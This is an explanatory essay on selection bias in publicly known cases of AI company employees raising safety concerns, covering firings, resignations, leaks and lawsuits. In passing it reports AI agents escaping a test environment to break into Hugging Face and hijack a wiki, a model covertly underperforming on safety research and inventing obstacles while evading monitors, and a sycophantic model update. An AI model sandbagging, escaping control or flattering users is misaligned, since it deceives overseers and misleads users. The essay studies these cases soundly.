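# Selection bias in publicly known cases of AI employees raising concerns internally

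## Internal channels and the problem of unseen cases

Some employees of AI companies who believe their employer is taking an unacceptable risk or breaking its own rules tell a manager, a compliance officer or an internal committee. Outsiders mostly hear about the cases that end in a firing, a resignation, a leak, a lawsuit, a regulator's action or an incident that the company has to explain in public. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust", while the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A concern that a manager resolves quickly, or that an employee never raises, leaves nothing for a journalist to find. Judging internal reporting at AI companies by the cases in the news therefore leads to selection bias, because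 how a case ends affects whether it becomes public.

### What an AI employee may be worried about

A concern is an employee's worry about safety, security or a breach of company rules, whether or not the employee voices it. The definition has to include unvoiced worries because a count of reported concerns would leave out an engineer who notices a hazard and says nothing, even though that engineer has noticed the same hazard as one who writes to the head of security.

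Many concerns at AI companies refer to a safety framework, which is a company's plan for identifying and responding to serious risks from its models. Several developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models have voluntarily published such plans since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most of the plans cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a plan in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The names differ (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but most of the plans work in much the same way. The company picks a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help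 a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It commits to testing its models for that capability and to having certain protections in place once a model reaches it, including safeguards against misuse and tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a copy. If the protections are not ready, the company holds the model back. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve plans and conditions for halting development in eight.

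For some time these were only promises. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a company could create a clear risk by releasing a model without following its own safety protocol, and still break no law. About three months later, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) legally required the largest developers to comply with their frameworks.

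Some concerns are about a company breaking its own published framework. A tester may discover that a team skipped an evaluation the framework required before release, or someone in infrastructure may find that far too many people can copy the weights. Either employee might then file an internal report of the violation, called a noncompliance report. Other concerns don't involve a rule. A researcher may think that a line of work is too dangerous to pursue, or that a model is being released a month too early, while colleagues with the same facts disagree.

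These concerns are hard to group together because some are easier to check than others. Records can show whether a test took place, but whether a release is premature is a judgement. A company can weigh an objection to a release seriously and go ahead anyway without its reporting system having failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that companies' frameworks differ in their risk thresholds, in how often they call for tests and in how far they commit to protective measures. The same conduct can therefore be a breach at one company and ordinary practice at another, so a tally of noncompliance reports would partly reflect how much each company had promised.

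### From a manager to the board, and outside

An internal channel is any route for raising a concern inside the company, such as a manager, a hotline, a compliance officer, a safety committee or the board. Companies usually arrange these channels in order of escalation, as in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

OpenAI tells its staff that safety concerns are often best raised in the normal course of research, product development and launches, since resolving them takes a lot of context. Employees who are uncomfortable with that, or who think the matter needs more attention, can go to the compliance team or use an anonymous hotline through which the company can reply without learning who they are. The compliance team reviews the concern with people who know the subject. They may conclude that the right people have made, or are making, the decision, or they may pass the matter up to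 senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that makes recommendations on models' capability levels and safeguards), or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

A concern can end at any stage of escalation, and if it ends quietly, the public never learns of it. At the lowest stage, even the company may not keep count. If an engineer objects in a launch meeting and the team runs the missing test the next day, that is arguably internal reporting at its best, but there may be no record of it. The compliance team can track only the concerns that reach it. Even a complete hotline log would show outsiders only the concerns that ordinary conversation had failed to settle, or that employees had not dared to raise in conversation.

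An employee does not have to try every internal channel before going outside the company. OpenAI tells staff they may go to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company first. In California, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employer may not retaliate against any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. Since the 2025 act, such violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The smaller group of employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also report certain catastrophic dangers that break no law.

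Going to the press is another matter: OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, media leaks included, among its examples of misconduct.

Concerns that employees report outside the company often stay out of public view. Regulators do not disclose most of the reports they receive, and the California Legislature exempted employees' reports under the 2025 act from the state's public records law. A concern becomes a public case, meaning one that outsiders can read about with the company identified, only if somebody publishes it.

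### Five tests of an effective channel

People who argue about whether a company's internal channels "work" often have different things in mind. It helps to split the question into five tests:

1. Employees who have concerns use the channel.
2. Somebody competent investigates what they report.
3. When a concern proves valid, the company corrects the problem.
4. Nobody harms the employee for having reported it.
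5. The employee learns the result.

Retaliation is harming an employee because they raised a concern. It includes dismissal, demotion, and less visible treatment such as cutting someone out of projects.

A hotline with no calls could belong to a company with no problems or to one where everybody is afraid to use it, and the call count alone can't show which. The US Justice Department's 2020 guidance on judging corporate compliance programmes addresses this problem. Its questions, as quoted by the legal commentary site JD Supra, include whether anyone has used the hotline and whether the company checks that employees know about it and feel comfortable using it, which is needed to interpret how much they use it.

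The second and third tests depend on what counts as an investigation and who decides that a concern is valid. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage of OpenAI's framework in which the company commits to "track and appropriately investigate" reports of noncompliance. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI classes noncompliance with the framework as an AI safety concern, and describes the review of such concerns as distinct from a formal investigation. The review aims to establish whether the right decision makers acted on sufficient information. (Intentional violations of safety policy count as misconduct and do go to investigators.) There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since many safety disputes are disagreements between informed people and a compliance officer is poorly placed to rule on them. But it means that a report can go through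 the whole process without anyone saying whether the employee was right. Whether such a channel passes the second test depends on whether this kind of review counts as an investigation.

A channel can pass some of the tests and fail others. If a company fixes a security hole within a week but then sidelines the engineer who found it, the channel passes the third test and fails the fourth. The next engineer will probably judge the channel by the sidelining rather than the fix, so in a year or two it may fail the first test as well. Another company's reviewers might look hard at a report, find that the employee had misread a test result, and never write back. The employee can't distinguish this from being ignored. If the employee resigns and talks to a reporter, readers will learn of a warning that the company brushed aside, even though the channel failed only the fifth test. The California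 Legislature apparently had this sort of silence in mind when it required the largest developers to send monthly updates to an employee who uses the anonymous process set up by the 2025 act. A channel can also fail in the opposite way, if managers thank employees who raise concerns, protect their jobs and keep them informed at each step, but don't change anything in response.

For this reason, a single verdict on a company's channels is seldom informative. If outsiders learn that a company fired someone who had raised a concern, that may bear on the fourth test, but only if the concern was the reason for the firing, which is usually disputed. They still know little about whether the company fixed the problem, and almost nothing about how many other employees used the same channel that year and were satisfied with the outcome.

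### The patients who sue

Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of observing a case depends on the outcome under study. Suppose someone tries to estimate how safe a hospital is using only the malpractice suits that patients filed against it last year. There are thirty suits, and the treatment did harm in every one. If the patients who sued are treated as a sample of all the hospital's patients, the estimated harm rate is 100 per cent.

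Nobody would judge a hospital by its malpractice suits alone, because everybody knows people who came home from one healthy and did not sue. The suits cover only patients who were both harmed and willing to sue. Reading the files more carefully or waiting for thirty more would not correct this, because the new cases would be selected in the same way.

We can't calculate the failure rate without knowing the total number of cases. Suppose a hospital has files on thirty patients it harmed last year. If it treated 300 patients, it harmed one in ten, which is enough to justify closing it. If it treated 30,000, it harmed one in a thousand. The thirty files would be identical in both situations, so reading them can't tell us which rate is correct.

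Ignoring the denominator makes harm look more common than it is, but counting only lawsuits makes it look rarer. Many harmed patients never sue. Some do not realise that a mistake caused their condition, some cannot face a trial, and some take a private settlement. If the hospital harmed 600 of its 30,000 patients, the true rate is one in fifty, twenty times the rate that the lawsuits suggest. The hospital's lawyers would therefore be as wrong to say "only thirty complaints in 30,000" as its critics would be to say that everyone who goes in comes out worse.

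Similar mistakes appear in arguments about AI companies. A critic lists employees who spoke up and lost their jobs, and concludes that people lose their jobs for speaking up. A company notes that few of its thousands of employees have ever complained in public, and concludes that its internal channels work well. But there would also be few public complaints if staff were too frightened to report anything. Most readers also lack the everyday knowledge that protects them from these mistakes in the hospital example. They do not know anyone at an AI company who raised a concern and had it resolved within days, or anyone who kept quiet.

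For internal channels there is no one correct denominator, because each of the five tests has its own.

| Test | A failure is… | Count it against… |
|---|---|---|
| Use | an employee who has a concern and tells nobody inside the company | all concerns, voiced or not |
| Investigation | a report that nobody looks into | concerns raised internally |
| Correction | a real problem that the company leaves in place after a report | concerns raised internally that were valid |
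| No harm | an employee who suffers retaliation | employees who raised concerns |
| Feedback | an employee who never hears the result | employees who raised concerns |

The first row is the hardest to fill in because no log contains the concerns that people kept to themselves, and only asking employees could reveal them. The other rows can in principle be counted, at least for reports that left a written trace, but the companies hold the counts. Outsiders learn some of what they know about developers' practices from employees, but Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of it is information the developers themselves disclosed, by choice or because a rule required it.

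An outsider therefore has only a handful of public cases, does not know how many concerns were raised in total, and strongly suspects that the public cases are not typical. If nearly all the known cases ended badly, their value as evidence about the channels depends on how often concerns that ended well become public. If those concerns almost never do, nearly all the known cases would be bad ones whether a company handled 99% of concerns properly or only 10%, and an outsider could not tell the two companies apart by the proportion of bad endings in the news.

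## How AI cases have become public

The event that makes a case public, such as a firing or a leak, largely determines which parts of the story outsiders learn. An employee who resigns can describe a concern at length without saying how managers responded, while a company's postmortem may explain the fix in detail but omit who first raised the problem. Groups such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative collect these cases, but listing them together makes them look more alike than they are.

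### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, access for six days to investigate, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on it, and was trying to get AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice when it misbehaves. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

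Around the start of October OpenAI fired all three. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, and that OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. For a week outsiders knew very little else. The three had not commented, and on 5 October Nolan wrote that it was still unclear what they had allegedly shared or with whom, although Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. By then Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had written that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

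On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their accounts in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI's compliance team can escalate an employee's concern to the first two. In the letter, and in posts on X the same day, each described a different dismissal.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, or when. Forlini quotes him as replying, "Talking to METR was my job."

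Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he was discussing his work on monitorability with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

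Wang's case, as she tells it, did not involve outside groups. She says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages and her own arrived in one combined inbox. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

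All three deny being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's newest models. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader endorsed the researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not directly answer when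 TechCrunch asked which policies the three had violated and how it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

It came out later in October that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). On 29 October, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They set a deadline of 13 November and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

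Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked to outside safety organisations, or that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether any of this broke the rules at the time, and whether it was the real reason for the firings. Even if an employee broke a rule, the company might have overlooked it in anyone else. In their letter, the researchers describe the internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation as still under development during the investigation, which leaves some room for a breach. The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because they are consistent with both hiding a leak and ordinary caution, and if the messages are gone, neither side can show what was in them.

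Outsiders could judge the motive better if they knew how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. If, say, twenty people had informal chats with outside evaluators that summer and OpenAI fired only the two who were also publicly asking companies to slow down, that would look bad for OpenAI. Its explanation would be much easier to believe if it fired everyone it caught, whatever their views. CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing development, but many of their colleagues held similar views. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter calling for tools to slow AI development.

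Neither side in this much-discussed case has described a specific warning that one of the three raised through an internal channel before the firings and that OpenAI disregarded. Wang's request to the IT department comes closest. By her account, she reported a security problem to the people responsible for it, and they did not fix it. Balesni, by contrast, says that board members and executives discussed his worry about monitorability and supported his work on it. Korbak and colleagues write in the letter that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of the firings. They complain that the dismissals have now frightened the people who remain.

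The word "whistleblower" is also legally awkward. California law protects reports made inside the company and reports to the government, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosure to a private safety organisation. Bullock declined to judge whether the firings were right.

Outsiders know about the OpenAI firings because somebody talked to a newspaper. The three people fired say it wasn't them and that they would rather have stayed out of the spotlight. The case was also more likely to become public because OpenAI fired all three at once, and two of them had worked on the investigation of an incident that was still in the news. If a less prominent company had dismissed one engineer over similar conduct at a quieter time, the dismissal might well have stayed an ordinary personnel matter.

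### Firings whose explanation changed later

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how much a case can change after it becomes public. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo first reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, who worked on its safety team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. They wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked. According to Silicon UK's summary of the report, the firings followed an internal investigation. Anyone compiling a list of safety concerns that month would have had no reason to include either man.

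In June Aschenbrenner gave a longer account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had sent it to members of the board after a security incident. He said HR formally warned him for going to the board, and that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason. He said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

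If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI retaliated against him for using the highest internal channel available; if OpenAI is right, it fired him for breaking a confidentiality rule, not for the concern he raised. Either way, his internal report became public only because he described it two months after he was fired. If an employee in his position had wanted a quiet life, or had signed an agreement not to criticise the company, the public would have known only about the alleged leak.

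A third firing at OpenAI followed a similar pattern. According to the radio station KFGO, The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

In each of these disputes, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to the concern, and the former employee rejected it. A company that used pretexts to get rid of critics would produce this pattern, but so would one that never retaliated, because raising concerns is part of safety staff's job. Almost any safety researcher who loses a job, for whatever reason, will have objected to something in the previous year, and some will sincerely believe they lost it because they objected.

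### Resignations

An employee who resigns can choose when to speak and what to say, and some say very little. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future, more capable AI, left in May 2024, he at first posted only "I resigned." Fortune (2024) grouped his departure with four others, including Aschenbrenner's, and called them an exodus of safety researchers. Three days after his post, Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and thought that safety had taken a back seat to products.

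Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had left the month before. In his case, there is evidence that he raised concerns internally. He told The New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more effort on guarding against AI's risks. He said Altman seemed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), and that the company's communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

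By Kokotajlo's account, the channel he used was about as direct as possible, and he did not say that anyone punished him for using it. He says the failure was that nothing happened afterwards. But "pivot to safety" is a request about priorities, and honest people could disagree about whether OpenAI had met it.

Kokotajlo was free to say this because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had expected his refusal to cost his family most of its wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and after the Vox report it dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Before then, an employee who left OpenAI because of a safety concern had a strong financial reason to give some other explanation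 or none. The small number of public resignations over safety in those years is therefore poor evidence that few people left for that reason.

Departures have since become more public. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left or announced their departure, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". A researcher who left OpenAI wrote in The New York Times about the risk that advertising in ChatGPT would manipulate users. Both raised serious worries, mainly about where a company or the world was heading, but readers learned little about whether anyone had investigated a complaint.

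Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and gave dire public warnings about where the technology was going. His resignation drew attention from lawmakers and others well outside the field. NPR names the Hugging Face break-in, an incident at a competitor, as one of the causes. It mentions no complaint inside Anthropic, whether to a manager, a compliance officer or the board. Coxon may well have raised the matter with colleagues first, as most people would before leaving a job over it. But without evidence of an internal report, the case can't show whether Anthropic's internal channels work. For now, it should be counted as a public concern about AI rather than an internal report that a company handled badly.

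Cases that become public through resignations leave out employees who lose an argument and stay. They may have decided that the company had a point, that they could do more good from inside, or that they needed the salary. They probably outnumber those who resign, since changing one's mind or putting up with a decision is much easier than giving up a job.

### Leaks

Readers sometimes learn from a leak what an employee said, who heard it and how they answered, which they almost never learn from a firing or a resignation. In the clearest example, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this account from the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The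 lawmakers added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

If the account is accurate, the employees used an internal channel, the executives understood their point and overruled them, and the danger was real. OpenAI has since given some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. In late October it said that it had run its new monitors on a replay of the incident and that they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That doesn't prove that the two employees were asking for the same kind of monitoring, or that the company could have built it in time.

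Outsiders heard about this warning, though, only after a break-in that made international headlines. Employees at fast-moving companies probably complain about thin monitoring fairly often. When nothing goes wrong afterwards, reporters have no reason to ask about those complaints, and employees have no reason to risk their jobs by disclosing them. So the leaked warnings tend to be the ones that came true, and anyone who reads only those will think that the executives who overruled them were ignoring unusually good advice. Some of them were, but others may have already heard many similar warnings that came to nothing.

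The leak about Tumbler Ridge also followed a disaster, a mass shooting in the British Columbia town in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous summer for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI said that it had banned the account, and that the activity had not met its threshold for going to the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

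Several parts of the internal process worked in this case. Staff noticed the problem, argued about it openly and got a decision from people with the authority to make one. They disagreed about how to weigh the privacy of the many users who have violent fantasies but no plans against the chance of stopping one attack. The outcome makes the decision look terrible. Judging whether the reporting threshold was reasonable would also require seeing the accounts that the company discussed in the same way and did not report, and whose owners never hurt anyone.

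Some leaks reveal a concern but not how the company handled it. The Information's September article reported that OpenAI's newest model might be harder to monitor, but readers could not tell from that whether staff had taken the matter to the board or whether the board had listened. Anonymity limits what readers can check in every leak. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to the press as misconduct, so sources have good reason to stay anonymous, and readers then can't tell whether a source attended the meeting, heard about it secondhand or has a grudge against someone who was there. Companies are also at a disadvantage, because answering a partial account properly may mean disclosing more confidential material.

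### Lawsuits and official inquiries

A lawsuit produces a public document with names and dates. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court for wrongful dismissal. He alleges that he warned the chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that it fired him in September, days after his most direct written complaints. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods.

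A complaint presents one side's case, and a lawyer writes it to win. Unlike an interview, it commits the employee to details that the other side can test, such as who received which warning on what day. But testing them takes years, and many employment disputes never get that far. Some go to private arbitration because the employment contract requires it, and others end in settlements that bind both sides to silence. If Figure and Gruendel settled, outsiders would have only the allegations and the denial.

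Litigation can also expose a concern that has little to do with the claim in court. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and in October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. Sutskever testified that in 2023 he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Reporters had already written about the memo using unnamed sources, but the transcript put Sutskever's own account on the record, two years after he sent it.

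The memo reached the top of the company and helped lead the board to dismiss Altman, though the board reinstated him within days. It is less clear whether the memo raised a safety concern. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI to review the episode, concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of worries about product safety or security. Dishonesty towards a board can still be a safety problem, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee the company properly. The public has Sutskever's testimony because a wealthy rival with his own grievance paid lawyers to obtain it, which will happen with few other employees' memos.

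Officials can also demand documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the October firings, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks related to its models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan. Investigators could find warnings that no employee has mentioned to a reporter, although they usually keep what they collect confidential until they bring a case. In their letter, which has no legal force, the House Democrats asked whether OpenAI has fired anybody else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. A full answer would show outsiders how complete their list of dismissals is.

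### Accounts from the companies themselves

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a postmortem published that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that its formal tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would let such impressions block future launches.

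This is one of the few public cases in which a company overruled doubts from employees or contractors and later said they had been right to worry, without a dismissal, a resignation or a leak. OpenAI wrote that the testers had been uneasy about the model's tone and style, but that nobody doing hands-on testing had explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company could not have kept the failure private, because users were already posting the model's flattery on social media, but it could have explained the technical causes well without mentioning the testers.

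Anthropic has disclosed smaller failings that no outsider had noticed. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it reported on its first review of how well it had followed the old version. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear about how to record changes to some placeholder tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Publishing them counts in the company's favour, since it could have kept quiet without consequences. But Anthropic carried out the review and judged the severity of the lapses itself, and it mentioned no employees. A reader can't tell whether somebody had reported the late evaluations at the time, or whether the review found anything that Anthropic decided not to publish.

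OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* in November 2026, after staff saw GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they used it for safety research. The company followed this up with matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's automated monitors had mostly missed the behaviour, so the company had no reliable way to detect it other than its employees' observations. It published the result before it had found the exact cause, which is unusual because companies tend to wait until they can also announce a solution.

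That case looks like a success for internal reporting, because people noticed something odd, colleagues investigated it, and the company made it public. But it was probably an easier concern to raise than most, since an employee who reports that a model is sabotaging safety research doesn't have to accuse a manager of anything. The published account also doesn't describe how employees passed on their observations inside OpenAI, so readers wouldn't know if the first person to notice had spent two months trying to get somebody to listen.

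Companies can also disclose incidents late. Nolan describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months and said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents. Some of its employees must have known about the hijacking during those months, but if any of them argued for disclosing it sooner, that is not publicly known.

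Companies' own accounts are also a selected sample. Newspapers are most likely to hear of a concern when somebody is angry or something terrible has happened, while companies are most likely to publish one when the problem is already visible, is small, or reflects well on the people who found it. Combining the two kinds of case doesn't produce a balanced sample, because both sources are likely to miss a moderately serious concern that a manager handled badly but that led to no injury and left no ex-employee furious.

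| Surfacing route | What it tends to reveal | What it tends to hide | Who controls the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | That a dispute existed, and the reasons each side gives for the dismissal | The evidence behind the dismissal, and how the company treated others who did the same | The company at first; the former employee too, if willing to speak |
| Resignation | The employee's worries, often about the company's general direction | Whether anyone investigated an internal report, and the people who lost an argument and stayed | The employee, within the limits of any exit agreement |
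| Leak | What staff told managers and how the managers replied | The source's position and motives, and similar warnings that came to nothing | The source and the journalist |
| Lawsuit | Dated allegations, documents and sworn testimony | Disputes that end in arbitration or a private settlement | The parties and their lawyers, under the court's rules |
| Regulator's action | Records that the company would not have volunteered | Most of what investigators collect, unless they bring a case | The regulator |
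| Company account | Technical causes, corrections and sometimes overruled doubts | Who raised the concern, how long it took, and the cases the company kept to itself | The company |

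## How the filter distorts the picture

A concern goes through several steps before outsiders can read about it: it arises, an employee usually raises it, the company resolves it or fails to, someone takes it further, and someone publishes it. Most concerns drop out along the way, but anyone who guesses the odds at each step can calculate how misleading the public cases are.

### Five steps from worry to news story

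The number of concerns that arise depends on how many risks a company takes and how many people are in a position to notice them. *Anonymous Sources*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's catalogue of cases in which unnamed insiders talked to journalists, includes a report that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small will probably notice fewer hazards than a team of a hundred, even if its company has more of them.

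An employee who notices a problem then either tells somebody inside the company or keeps quiet. People are more likely to speak up if they know where to go, expect a fair hearing, and can see that the last person who did so kept their job. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) analysed notes on 1,000 people who had phoned a British advice line about wrongdoing at work. Of these, 132 intended to raise their concern but had not yet done so. But people who phone an advice line are already closer to speaking up than most, so the notes provide little information about employees who never considered it.

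Whether the company resolves a concern depends partly on how much time or money the fix would take. An engineer who points out a skipped test is asking for a day's work, while one who thinks a launch should wait three months is asking for far more, often from the people who set the launch date. In 72% of the British cases, the alleged wrongdoer was senior to the person complaining. Unresolved concerns therefore tend to be more contentious and take more time or money to fix than resolved ones, so differences between the two groups don't reflect only how well managers listened.

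Next, an employee who got nowhere either persists or drops the matter. In the British sample, 868 people had raised their concern at least once, 484 at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times, the most the researchers counted. Some people stopped because the problem was solved and others just never phoned back, so these figures don't cleanly measure how many gave up. Most people who persisted still raised the concern internally. About 60% of third attempts went to somebody in the organisation, and the share going outside reached half only at the fourth attempt. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also cite an Australian study of public sector workers, in which 97% of whistleblowing started internally and 90% never left the organisation. If AI employees behave similarly, outsiders miss most of the concerns that companies handled badly and nearly all of those they handled well.

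Punishment can push people to keep raising their concerns. In interviews with American whistleblowers that Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe, managers' attempts to discredit or punish employees were often what turned them into "persistent resisters". Having nobody useful to tell discourages people, because an engineer has little reason to contact a regulator who they expect won't understand the problem. In an AIWI survey of employees at frontier AI companies, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, though people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually wary.

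Finally, somebody has to publish the story. An employee who goes outside the company may speak only to a lawyer or an agency, and a journalist needs confirmation and a reason for readers to care. AIWI lists sixteen anonymous AI safety cases from March 2025 to February 2026, and the number of sources per case ranges from one to more than thirty. A worry shared by thirty people is much easier to publish than one known to only two, because the reporter can check it and the company will struggle to work out who talked.

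### The share of failures among public cases

Three numbers are enough to describe this process for concerns that employees raise internally. The resolution rate, q, is the share of concerns that the company investigates and adequately addresses. The other two are visibility rates. An unresolved concern becomes a public case with probability f, and a resolved one does so with probability s. The value of f depends mostly on the last two steps, persistence and publication. If employees take 60% of unresolved concerns further and journalists publish half of those, f is 30%. A resolved concern becomes public mainly when the company chooses to write about it, so s is presumably tiny.

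Suppose employees raise N concerns. The company leaves (1 − q)N of them unresolved, and (1 − q)fN of those become public. It resolves the other qN, of which qsN become public. Counting each unresolved concern as a failure of the channel, and dividing public failures by all public cases, gives:

share of failures among public cases = (1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qs]

N cancels out, so the share is the same whether the company received twenty concerns or two thousand.

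Suppose employees at each of two companies raise 200 concerns. One company's channel resolves 90% of them and the other's resolves 50%. At both, f is 30% and s is 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

| | Channel that resolves 90% | Channel that resolves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved concerns | 20 | 100 |
| Unresolved concerns that become public | 6 | 30 |
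| Resolved concerns | 180 | 100 |
| Resolved concerns that become public | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected public cases | about 7 | about 30 |
| Share of public cases that are failures | 87% | 98% |

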